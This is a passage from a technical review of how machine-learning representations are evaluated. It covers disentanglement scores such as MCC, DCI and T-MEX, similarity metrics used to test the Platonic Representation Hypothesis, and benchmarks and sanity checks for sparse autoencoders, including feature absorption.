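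If there are ten independent factors and chance spreads this unit evenly, an encoder that keeps nine factors scores 0.86, because each code has 90% of its importance for its own factor and 10% for the missing one. With five kept, half of each code's importance goes to the five missing factors, and the score is 0.35. With one kept, the score is 0. This matches the measured decline. A paper that reports DCI for an encoder with missing factors should therefore specify how it scaled the importances.

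**Surplus codes.** An encoder can represent each factor by several codes that no other factor affects, such as a sine and a cosine. MCC, which pairs each factor with only one code, fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the codes together still determined every factor. DCI stayed near 1. But when every code was a linear mix of all the factors, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This may be because a large set of mixtures usually includes some that are close to a single factor, and the predictor can use those.

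**Random codes.** MCC reached 0.83 for random codes when there were as many codes as factors and half as many codes as samples. Two unrelated quantities rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a sample. With n samples it is typically around 1/√n in size, or 0.22 for 20 samples. MCC then searches m codes for the best match to each factor, and Joshi and colleagues estimate the best of m chance correlations as

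√(2 ln m / n)

This approximation gives 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples, well short of 0.83, though it does show why the score grows with the number of codes and shrinks with the number of samples. They attribute the gap to the approximation being loose for small samples. However, under the exact distribution for normally distributed data, the best of ten chance correlations is about 0.42, so something else in the computation probably raised the score as well.

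The formula also doesn't support their rule that MCC is unreliable whenever there are more than a tenth as many codes as samples. With 1,000 codes and 2,000 samples, the ratio is still one half, but the formula gives only 0.08. Their other recommendation, to compute every score on random codes too, with the same number of codes, factors and samples, is safer. R² stayed close to 0 for random codes because they computed it on samples that they had not used to fit the regression.

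### More than one correct list of factors

All these scores require a list of true factors, and the same system can have several such lists. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a resistor whose resistance R depends on its temperature T. The voltage V across it is the current I times R. Only two of these four quantities vary independently, so an encoder that outputs T and I has all the information, as does one that outputs V and I (as long as the current is not zero).

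Suppose that the current I through a resistor is −1 or 1 and the resistance is 1 when cold and 3 when hot, with all four combinations equally likely. An encoder that outputs the voltage V and the current I has an MCC of 1 if the true factors are voltage and current, but 0.5 if they are temperature and current, because voltage has zero correlation with temperature. Which variable counts as entangled also depends on the choice of factors. V mixes temperature and current, but if the factors are voltage and current, then temperature is the mixture, since the resistance is V/I. Someone who wants to prevent overheating would choose temperature as a factor, while someone designing a power supply would choose voltage.

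An encoder loses no information by omitting a factor that is jointly determined by two others, but none of the scores that Joshi and colleagues tested accounted for this. A flexible regression could in principle predict voltage from current and temperature, but the regression in their experiment failed to find a relation of this kind, so R² penalised an encoder that had kept all the information.

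*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "ground-truth" variables as reference points for stating which distinctions someone can recover from given data and assumptions, not as the one correct set of concepts. On this view, an MCC of 0.5 means that the encoder does not match a particular list of variables, and whether that is a fault depends on why someone chose them.

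### Testing each code against each factor

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose *T-MEX*, an alternative to MCC for factors that influence one another. They say that a linear mix of such factors gets an MCC of 1. This is true only in the limit of perfect correlation, but T-MEX also detects the mixing at lower correlations. For each code and factor, they test whether the code is independent of the factor once all the other factors are known. The T-MEX score is the number of results that disagree with the dependences the theorem allows, so lower is better.

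Among samples with the same z1, a clean copy of z1 does not vary with z2, but the code z1 + 0.5·z2 does, however strongly the two factors are correlated. The other code has the same fault, so with enough data T-MEX is 2 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9.

They tried this in a simulation where z1 influences z2 and z3, and where a single code should measure only z1. The table gives averages over 50 datasets.

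| Code | T-MEX | R² for z1 | R² for z2 | R² for z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, plus 0.2·z2 − 0.1·z3 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The fully trained code predicts z2 and z3 well only because z1 influences them. Contaminating the code with z2 and z3 lowered its R² for both, so a researcher who looked for a low R² on the unwanted factors would have preferred the contaminated code. T-MEX ranks the two codes correctly. Even a perfect code would have an expected score of up to 0.1, because each of the two tests for an unwanted factor gives a false positive up to 5% of the time. The measured score of 0.12 is close to that.

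Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to 2,400 classifiers that label video frames of ants as grooming or not. These labels are used to estimate how exposure to a chemical changes grooming. An accurate classifier can still bias this estimate, for instance if it labels more frames as grooming in exposed ants than in unexposed ants that groom just as much. The researchers tested whether each classifier's label depended on exposure, given the true label. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those for which the test found no dependence had smaller errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). The p-value is probably too small, because the classifiers all used the same videos and pretrained image features and so were not independent.

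T-MEX also has weaknesses. It counts a trace of an unwanted factor as heavily as an even mixture if the sample is large enough to detect the trace. In a small sample it can miss a real mixture, especially if the factors are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, fixing z1 leaves only 19% of the variance of z2 for the test. T-MEX also fails when one factor determines another. The resistor's resistance cannot vary once its temperature is fixed, so no test can then show that a code for resistance depends on resistance. A perfect encoder therefore gets a bad score if the list of factors includes both.

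### What all the best solutions have in common

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) question the goal of recovering one true set of factors. They call a representation causal if some causal model of it correctly predicts the effects of a chosen set of interventions, given a rule that matches real actions to interventions. Many representations of the same system can qualify, including a constant one, so a useful representation must meet further requirements. They suggest that identifiability research could instead examine whether all the representations that maximise a training objective share the properties people want.

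Suppose an objective reaches its maximum at the aligned encoder of the dot and at every rotation of that encoder. Any of these encoders is acceptable for training a linear classifier on the codes, but someone who wants to move the dot by changing one code needs a stronger theorem or a different objective.

Yao and colleagues make a similar point about estimating causal effects. A researcher can adjust for a hidden variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome by using any invertible recoding of it, because holding the recoded value fixed also holds the original fixed. The recoding can even mix several such variables, as long as the mixture is invertible. But if the hidden variable is the outcome itself, the researcher needs its actual values, because recoding it changes the size of the average effect.

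Both kinds of theorem apply only if their assumptions hold and training reaches the maximum. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested this with a real optical device. A camera photographs a coloured light through two rotating polarising filters, and the five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the two filter angles. They trained a method whose theorem, in the form they used, assumes that the factors determine the image without noise. On simulated, noise-free images its MCC was 0.891, but on real photographs it was 0.285, and five training runs gave very different causal graphs. The photographs did contain the information, since an ordinary supervised network could predict all five factors from them. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. Even the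 0.891 is hard to interpret, because they drew the factors from a causal model in which some depend on others, and MCC alone cannot distinguish good recovery from codes that mix correlated factors.

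## Similarity between networks: what counts as converging

The scores in the previous section compare codes with a list of true factors. Nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs and text, but researchers can still compare two networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and captions as shadows of the same world. Better networks supposedly recover more of that world.

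Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a range of later tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how similarly the vision models arranged the images and the language models arranged the captions. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better.

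### Five ways to be alike

Run two networks on the same n inputs. Let X be the table of the first network's codes, with one row per input and one column per code, and let Y be the same table for the second network. Subtract each column's mean. The networks may have different numbers of codes, and no code in one has to correspond to a code in the other, so the usual metrics each ignore certain differences:

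- *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's codes and the weighted sum of Y's codes that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map turns X into Y.
- *Procrustes distance* is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. It is 0 if the codes are the same up to rotation.
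- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distance between every two inputs in each network and correlates the ranks in the two lists. It is 1 if both networks put all the distances in the same order.
- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the inner products between inputs. It is 1 if the codes are the same up to rotation and a common rescaling.
- *Mutual nearest neighbours* finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share that they have in common.

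The formula for linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The table compares the aligned encoder of the dot on a square with three other encoders, for dots spread evenly over the square. Both sets of codes are scaled to a total size of 1 before the Procrustes distance is computed. The last column is an approximation for many dots and small neighbourhoods.

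| Second encoder | CCA | Procrustes distance | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x, 10y) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Ten copies of x, one of y | 1 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

None of these metrics distinguishes the rotated encoder from the aligned one, so none measures disentanglement. The encoder with ten copies computes nothing new, and a later layer could easily undo the copying. Its CKA is lower only because the copies give x ten times the weight of y. Copying both codes ten times would leave CKA at 1.

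If two networks agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the order of those distances and on every input's neighbours, but networks can share neighbours without sharing distances. For example, applying an increasing function to all of one network's distances leaves its RSA and shared-neighbour scores against the original at 1, but can lower CKA.

### The score of two unrelated networks

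Suppose that both networks have d codes, all independent draws from the same bell curve with variance 1. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products that average zero, and its square is n on average. So ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². XᵀX has entries of this kind too, but its d diagonal entries are each about n, which adds n²d. The product in the denominator is therefore about nd² + n²d, and

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

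Two unrelated networks with as many codes as inputs therefore score about 0.5. The formula gives 0.976 for 200 inputs and 8,192 codes, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same value on random numbers in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. The score is high because a few points in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and about equally far apart, regardless of which network produced them.

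The codes of real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA over random pairings of the n inputs as √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where P is the effective number of directions over which a network's codes vary. CCA can be even less informative than CKA, because if both networks have at least n − 1 linearly independent codes, a linear map can fit either representation exactly to the other, even if the two are unrelated.

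The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the width. If the two networks are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in the second are a random selection from the n − 1 other inputs, so each of its neighbours in the first is among them with probability k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

*Debiased* CKA leaves out each input's inner product with itself and corrects for the remaining averages. In Tang and colleagues' example, it lowers the score from 0.976 to 0.001. But a score corrected for chance can still be high for reasons unrelated to learning. Seven language models from different families had debiased CKA scores between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. When Tang and colleagues reset all the models' weights to random values, the average was still 0.46. All the models read the same 200 questions, and even an untrained network probably gives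 similar questions similar codes. This effect matters less when one network sees images and the other sees captions.

### Calibrating the best match

Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 2 layers each have 4 pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 1 standard deviation above the average for the small networks and 3.2 for the large ones. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have more chances to get a high score by luck.

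Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for width and depth together by shuffling the data:

1. Score every pair of layers and record the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the second network's inputs, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Score every pair of layers again and record the highest score.
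4. Repeat this at least 200 times. Set the threshold τ so that at most 5% of the recorded scores, including s, exceed it.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.17. Identical representations still score 1.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, as Huh and colleagues had done. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models from five families trained in different ways. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability to predict text. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

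| Metric | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, while shared neighbourhoods remain. They propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. All 204 pairs still matched better than chance on both kinds of metric, and the correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity but not the similarity itself.

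The result weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied on mutual nearest neighbours, the metric that calibration leaves almost unchanged. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that they had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. But their hypothesis is about a shared model of reality, which goes well beyond shared neighbours.

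Gröger and colleagues also claim that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that replaces inner products with exp(−distance²/2σ²), and found no significant match for many pairs of models at σ = 0.1. This is weak evidence if the codes have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the image encoder DINOv2 on the same set of images, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour is about 0.80. That corresponds to a squared distance of 0.40, for which the formula gives exp(−20), or about two billionths, at σ = 0.1. Even nearest neighbours then contribute almost nothing to the score, so the test can hardly show whether their distances agree. At σ = 0.5 they do contribute, and the match was significant,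 although it stopped growing with model size.

### Has the global trend really gone?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.35 with a chance level of 0.30. The highest score is 0.45, from the first pair, but the highest score after shuffling is usually about 0.30, from the second, so the calibrated score is (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.21. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.39. A larger model can therefore get a lower calibrated score because one of its layers varies in many directions, even if the best match is in a different layer.

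Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models, measuring the trend by the rank correlation between CKA and model size. Calibrating the highest score changed the trend from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA. For Pythia it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its sign in all four families after calibration.

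The shuffling method is a valid test of whether two networks match at all, but the calibrated score is a doubtful measure of how the match grows with network size. Shi and colleagues conclude only that global convergence remains an open question, which is fair. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score, a seemingly obvious fix, also reversed the trend for LLaMA, contrary to their prediction.

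The two papers also differ on debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, and with 1,024 inputs it typically fluctuates by only about 0.001 by chance, so calibration should hardly matter. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06, which is hard to reconcile with Gröger and colleagues' drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues pooled models from different families, while Shi and colleagues measured trends within families, which may explain part of the difference.

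### How local are the shared neighbours?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the data, which is not very local. A small collection may contain few other cars, so the nearest neighbours of a car photograph in a vision model easily overlap with those of its caption in a language model. With millions of pictures, the nearest photograph in the vision model might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in the language model might name the same make of car.

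Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in this way. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Even at 1,024 pairs, the models shared only one or two neighbours out of ten. At a million pairs, better language models no longer matched the vision model better. But when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection, the score held up and better language models still matched the vision model better. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but not fine structure.

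When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of images from 256 to 16,384, keeping 10 neighbours, the median score of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of this drop to a change of scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. But scores for pairs of vision models fell much more slowly, and scores for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds hardly fell. Two networks can therefore make the same fine distinctions, though a vision model and a language model mostly don't.

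Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, the match with DINOv2 levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks improved, but it still rose to some extent as the models got better at predicting text.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the relevant contrast is whether a metric uses numerical distances, not whether it is local or global. CKA differs from mutual nearest neighbours in both respects, so the paper introduces a global metric that does not compare numerical distances. For each network, the metric connects all the inputs into a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that the two trees share. This score still rose with model size after calibration.

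However, every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the agreement was mostly local even though the tree is global. The other shared links usually outnumbered what chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with size.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree on its length:

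exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ )

D_X and D_Y are the rescaled distances, and τ here sets the tolerance. With stricter tolerances, the scores fell and the trend with model size flattened. Some of this follows from the formula. At τ = 0.01, a 5% difference in length reduces the weight to less than 0.01. If all scores shrink towards zero, so do the differences between small and large models. The lenient settings are therefore more informative about whether distances converge.

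Two networks could share neighbours but not distances if each applied its own increasing function to the same underlying distances. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a small theoretical model, where two training objectives lead to the same order of distances but different lengths. This doesn't seem to explain the real networks, which mostly disagree about which inputs are closer together. After a straight-line fit between the distances in a vision model and a language model, allowing any increasing function explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy.

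### Do the metrics respond to differences that matter?

A metric that is corrected for chance can still miss differences that affect how well a network does its task. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, proposed that a metric should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour but not to other changes. They measured behaviour by, for example, probe accuracy and performance on unfamiliar data, and compared networks with different random seeds or with some directions removed from their representations. CCA and CKA failed in different ways, and the older Procrustes distance did surprisingly well.

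CKA can stay close to 1 even when a representation loses important information. Suppose an encoder has one code that records brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and another that records the animal, with a standard deviation of 1. If we delete the second code, CKA between the old and new representations is above 0.9999, although a classifier can no longer identify the animal.

It is just as easy to produce a low CKA between representations that are nearly the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, 2022) changed the CKA between networks substantially with little effect on what the networks do. Suppose a network represents 1,000 inputs with 100 independent features of equal variance, and we move one input very far from the rest without changing its label. CKA between the representations before and after falls to about 0.01,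 although the other 999 inputs have not moved. If two unrelated networks both place the same input very far from the others, their CKA is close to 1.

Huh and colleagues' procedure limits such effects by clipping extreme values, but the result can then depend on the clipping. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found that CKA and mutual nearest neighbours in the middle layers of BLOOMZ both rose with model size, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. When they only scaled the codes to length 1, both measures fell with model size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, may depend on the preprocessing.

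Metrics that respond to different directions can also give different results for the same networks. Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed captions of photographs and compared the models' representations with those of DINOv2, a vision model. Similarity measured by CKA was 83–92% of the level found between two vision models, but by RSA it was only 51–58%. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and the models matched much more closely on these than on the rest. ReSi, a benchmark published by Klabunde and colleagues in 2025, tests many similarity measures on networks for images, text and graphs. Gröger and colleagues note that, in evaluations of this kind, the choice of metric can lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

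### Why networks might agree, and about what

To explain the pattern of shared neighbours, Bangachev and colleagues suppose that a network represents each input as a sum of directions, one for each of the input's attributes. Two inputs are then close if they have many attributes in common. Two networks can represent the same attributes but weight them differently, in which case they share neighbours but not distances. The model also predicts more agreement between networks for inputs that are common in the training data, and Bangachev and colleagues did find more agreement for frequent words than for rare ones.

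Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of metric should matter little if the task is hard enough. They prove that if two networks with no spare units match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, their individual units must also match in the first of these layers, apart from order and scale. The proof requires the task to use every unit. Large trained networks probably have many redundant units, and the disagreements between metrics suggest that current models do not meet this condition.

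Better networks can be less alike. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same data. For simple linear networks, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many examples as input dimensions, falls towards 0 as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, and reaches 0.5 with twice as many examples as dimensions. More data can therefore make two networks less alike. They found a similar dip in nonlinear networks, and cases where the networks that generalised better were less aligned.

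Even close agreement wouldn't show that networks have a correct model of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that metrics based on covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem: when several things occur together, which of them does a representation stand for? If most cows stand on grass, two networks may place the same pictures close together because of the cows, the grass or both, and their similarity score would be high in each case.

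## Interpretable features: how sparse autoencoders are scored

Similarity scores don't show which concepts a network represents, so finding out requires looking inside the network. In language models, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The obvious first step, which is to find the inputs that activate a neuron most and see what they share, therefore often fails.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. (A *feature* here is a concept that the model represents, not a factor in the data.) Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

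dogs (1, 0), tax law (−0.5, 0.87), red (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But if only one feature is present, a later layer can still identify it, because the activations have a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction and −0.5 with each of the other two.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover such directions from a model's activations x. It computes

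z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The entries of z are the autoencoder's own codes, which researchers call *latents*, and there are usually many more of them than neurons. Each column of W_dec is a direction, so x̂ rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions. In the example, three latents with the three directions above are enough. An input about tax law gives the products −0.5, 1 and −0.5, ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, and the sum is the tax-law direction itself.

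Researchers want each direction to be a meaningful feature of the model. Since nobody has a list of a language model's features, they train the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours explanations with few active latents. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps k per input on average. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activations on its own.

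Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term measures whether the latents are meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every input its own latent. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing.

### How sparsity can hide a feature

*Feature absorption* is a less extreme case in which the objective favours the wrong dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the word "short". Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular unit vectors s and t. Ignoring everything else, the activations are s for "snake" and s + t for "short". One dictionary has separate latents for s and t. Another replaces t with (s + t)/√2 and stops the s latent from firing on "short".

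| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent fires on | All S words | All S words except "short" |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latents on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

An encoder can easily do this, for example by measuring the activations along s − t, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so better optimisation would not remove the problem.

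Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned each one exactly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

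The same thing happens in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In one of them, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

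"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, and more of it in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latent is inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. The measure also doesn't work in the model's later layers, where attention has already copied the first letter to another position in the text.

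A feature that splits into several clear latents is less of a problem, because a person can label each one correctly. In another Gemma Scope autoencoder, for example, one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Latent 6510 is a bigger problem because its label looks right on nearly every example a person would check, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

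### What SAEBench measures

Researchers often compared new designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, and SAEBench therefore combines eight metrics. Besides reconstruction, absorption and the removal of knowledge from a model, it includes:

- *Automated interpretability.* A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which of a set of new texts activate the latent. The score is its accuracy.
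- *Sparse probing.* The program finds the latents most closely related to a concept, such as a person's profession, and trains a linear probe on only the best one, two or five.
- *RAVEL.* The program copies some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the representation of "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and at leaving other facts alone.
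- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR). A probe trained on biased data predicts profession partly from gender. The program sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP). The program zeroes the latents most important for one class, such as nurses, and measures how much more this damages the probe for that class than the probes for other classes.

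Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. In the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but in most designs they worsened absorption and SCR. A researcher who measured only reconstruction would have dismissed the Matryoshka design and missed the drawbacks of larger dictionaries.

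These comparisons help only if a high score requires meaningful features, and two papers from 2026 tested whether it does.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial activations, whose correct features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each input from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and the right target sparsity. The researchers measured the share of variance the reconstruction explained and compared each true direction with the most similar learned one.

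| Design | All features equally common: variance explained | Features recovered | Some features much rarer: variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none | About 71% | 7–9% |
| TopK | Near-perfect recovery of features | 99.9% | About 71% | 43% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK learned only three of the 3,200 directions to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This can happen because so many directions in so few dimensions overlap heavily, and different combinations of about 20 directions can produce nearly the same activations.

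When some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common ones. For some purposes, then, the low recovery rates are less serious than they look. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder that misses the rest can still describe a typical input well. But someone looking for a rare behaviour, such as deception, may need the features it misses.

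Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They attribute its advantage to the simplified data, since it had no clear edge over random baselines on real language models. However, that comparison used only benchmark scores, which may not detect better features. On another artificial dataset, with more realistic relations between features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, the average similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, which had led on SAEBench.

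### Random directions on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. In the third, the *soft-frozen* baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

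The table shows results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

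On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen baseline scored about 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90. The paper's headline comparison also includes baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder on both. Each baseline score is the best for its metric, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in about two thirds of the probing and editing comparisons.

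One explanation is that the metrics are weak. An autoencoder with 73,728 latents has so many candidates that some will match almost any concept by chance, and probing selects the best match. Searching over many random codes raises the MCC in the same way. In SAEBench, probing the best single neuron of the same layer, without an autoencoder, gave 0.65, about the same as the random encoder.

An edit that changes nothing should have a RAVEL score of about 0.5, because it fails completely at the intended change but leaves all the other facts alone. The random directions score only 0.05 above this baseline, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder. On a later layer of Gemma and on a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Hardly any editing took place there, so the random directions' similar scores are not evidence that they allow good editing.

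The other explanation is that the baselines are stronger than they sound. With random directions, the encoder can still learn when to use each one. The researchers also drew these directions to match the spread of the real activations, which raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57. With a random encoder, each latent still measures the activations of a trained language model. Texts on similar subjects have similar activations, so a latent that fires only for activations far along a random direction may respond to one subject.

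The soft-frozen baseline is the least constrained. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, and conclude that the latents improve through tiny adjustments. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still gain a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 is a substantial amount of learning. Latent 1085 carried the "starts with S" information with a similarity of only 0.12 to that feature.

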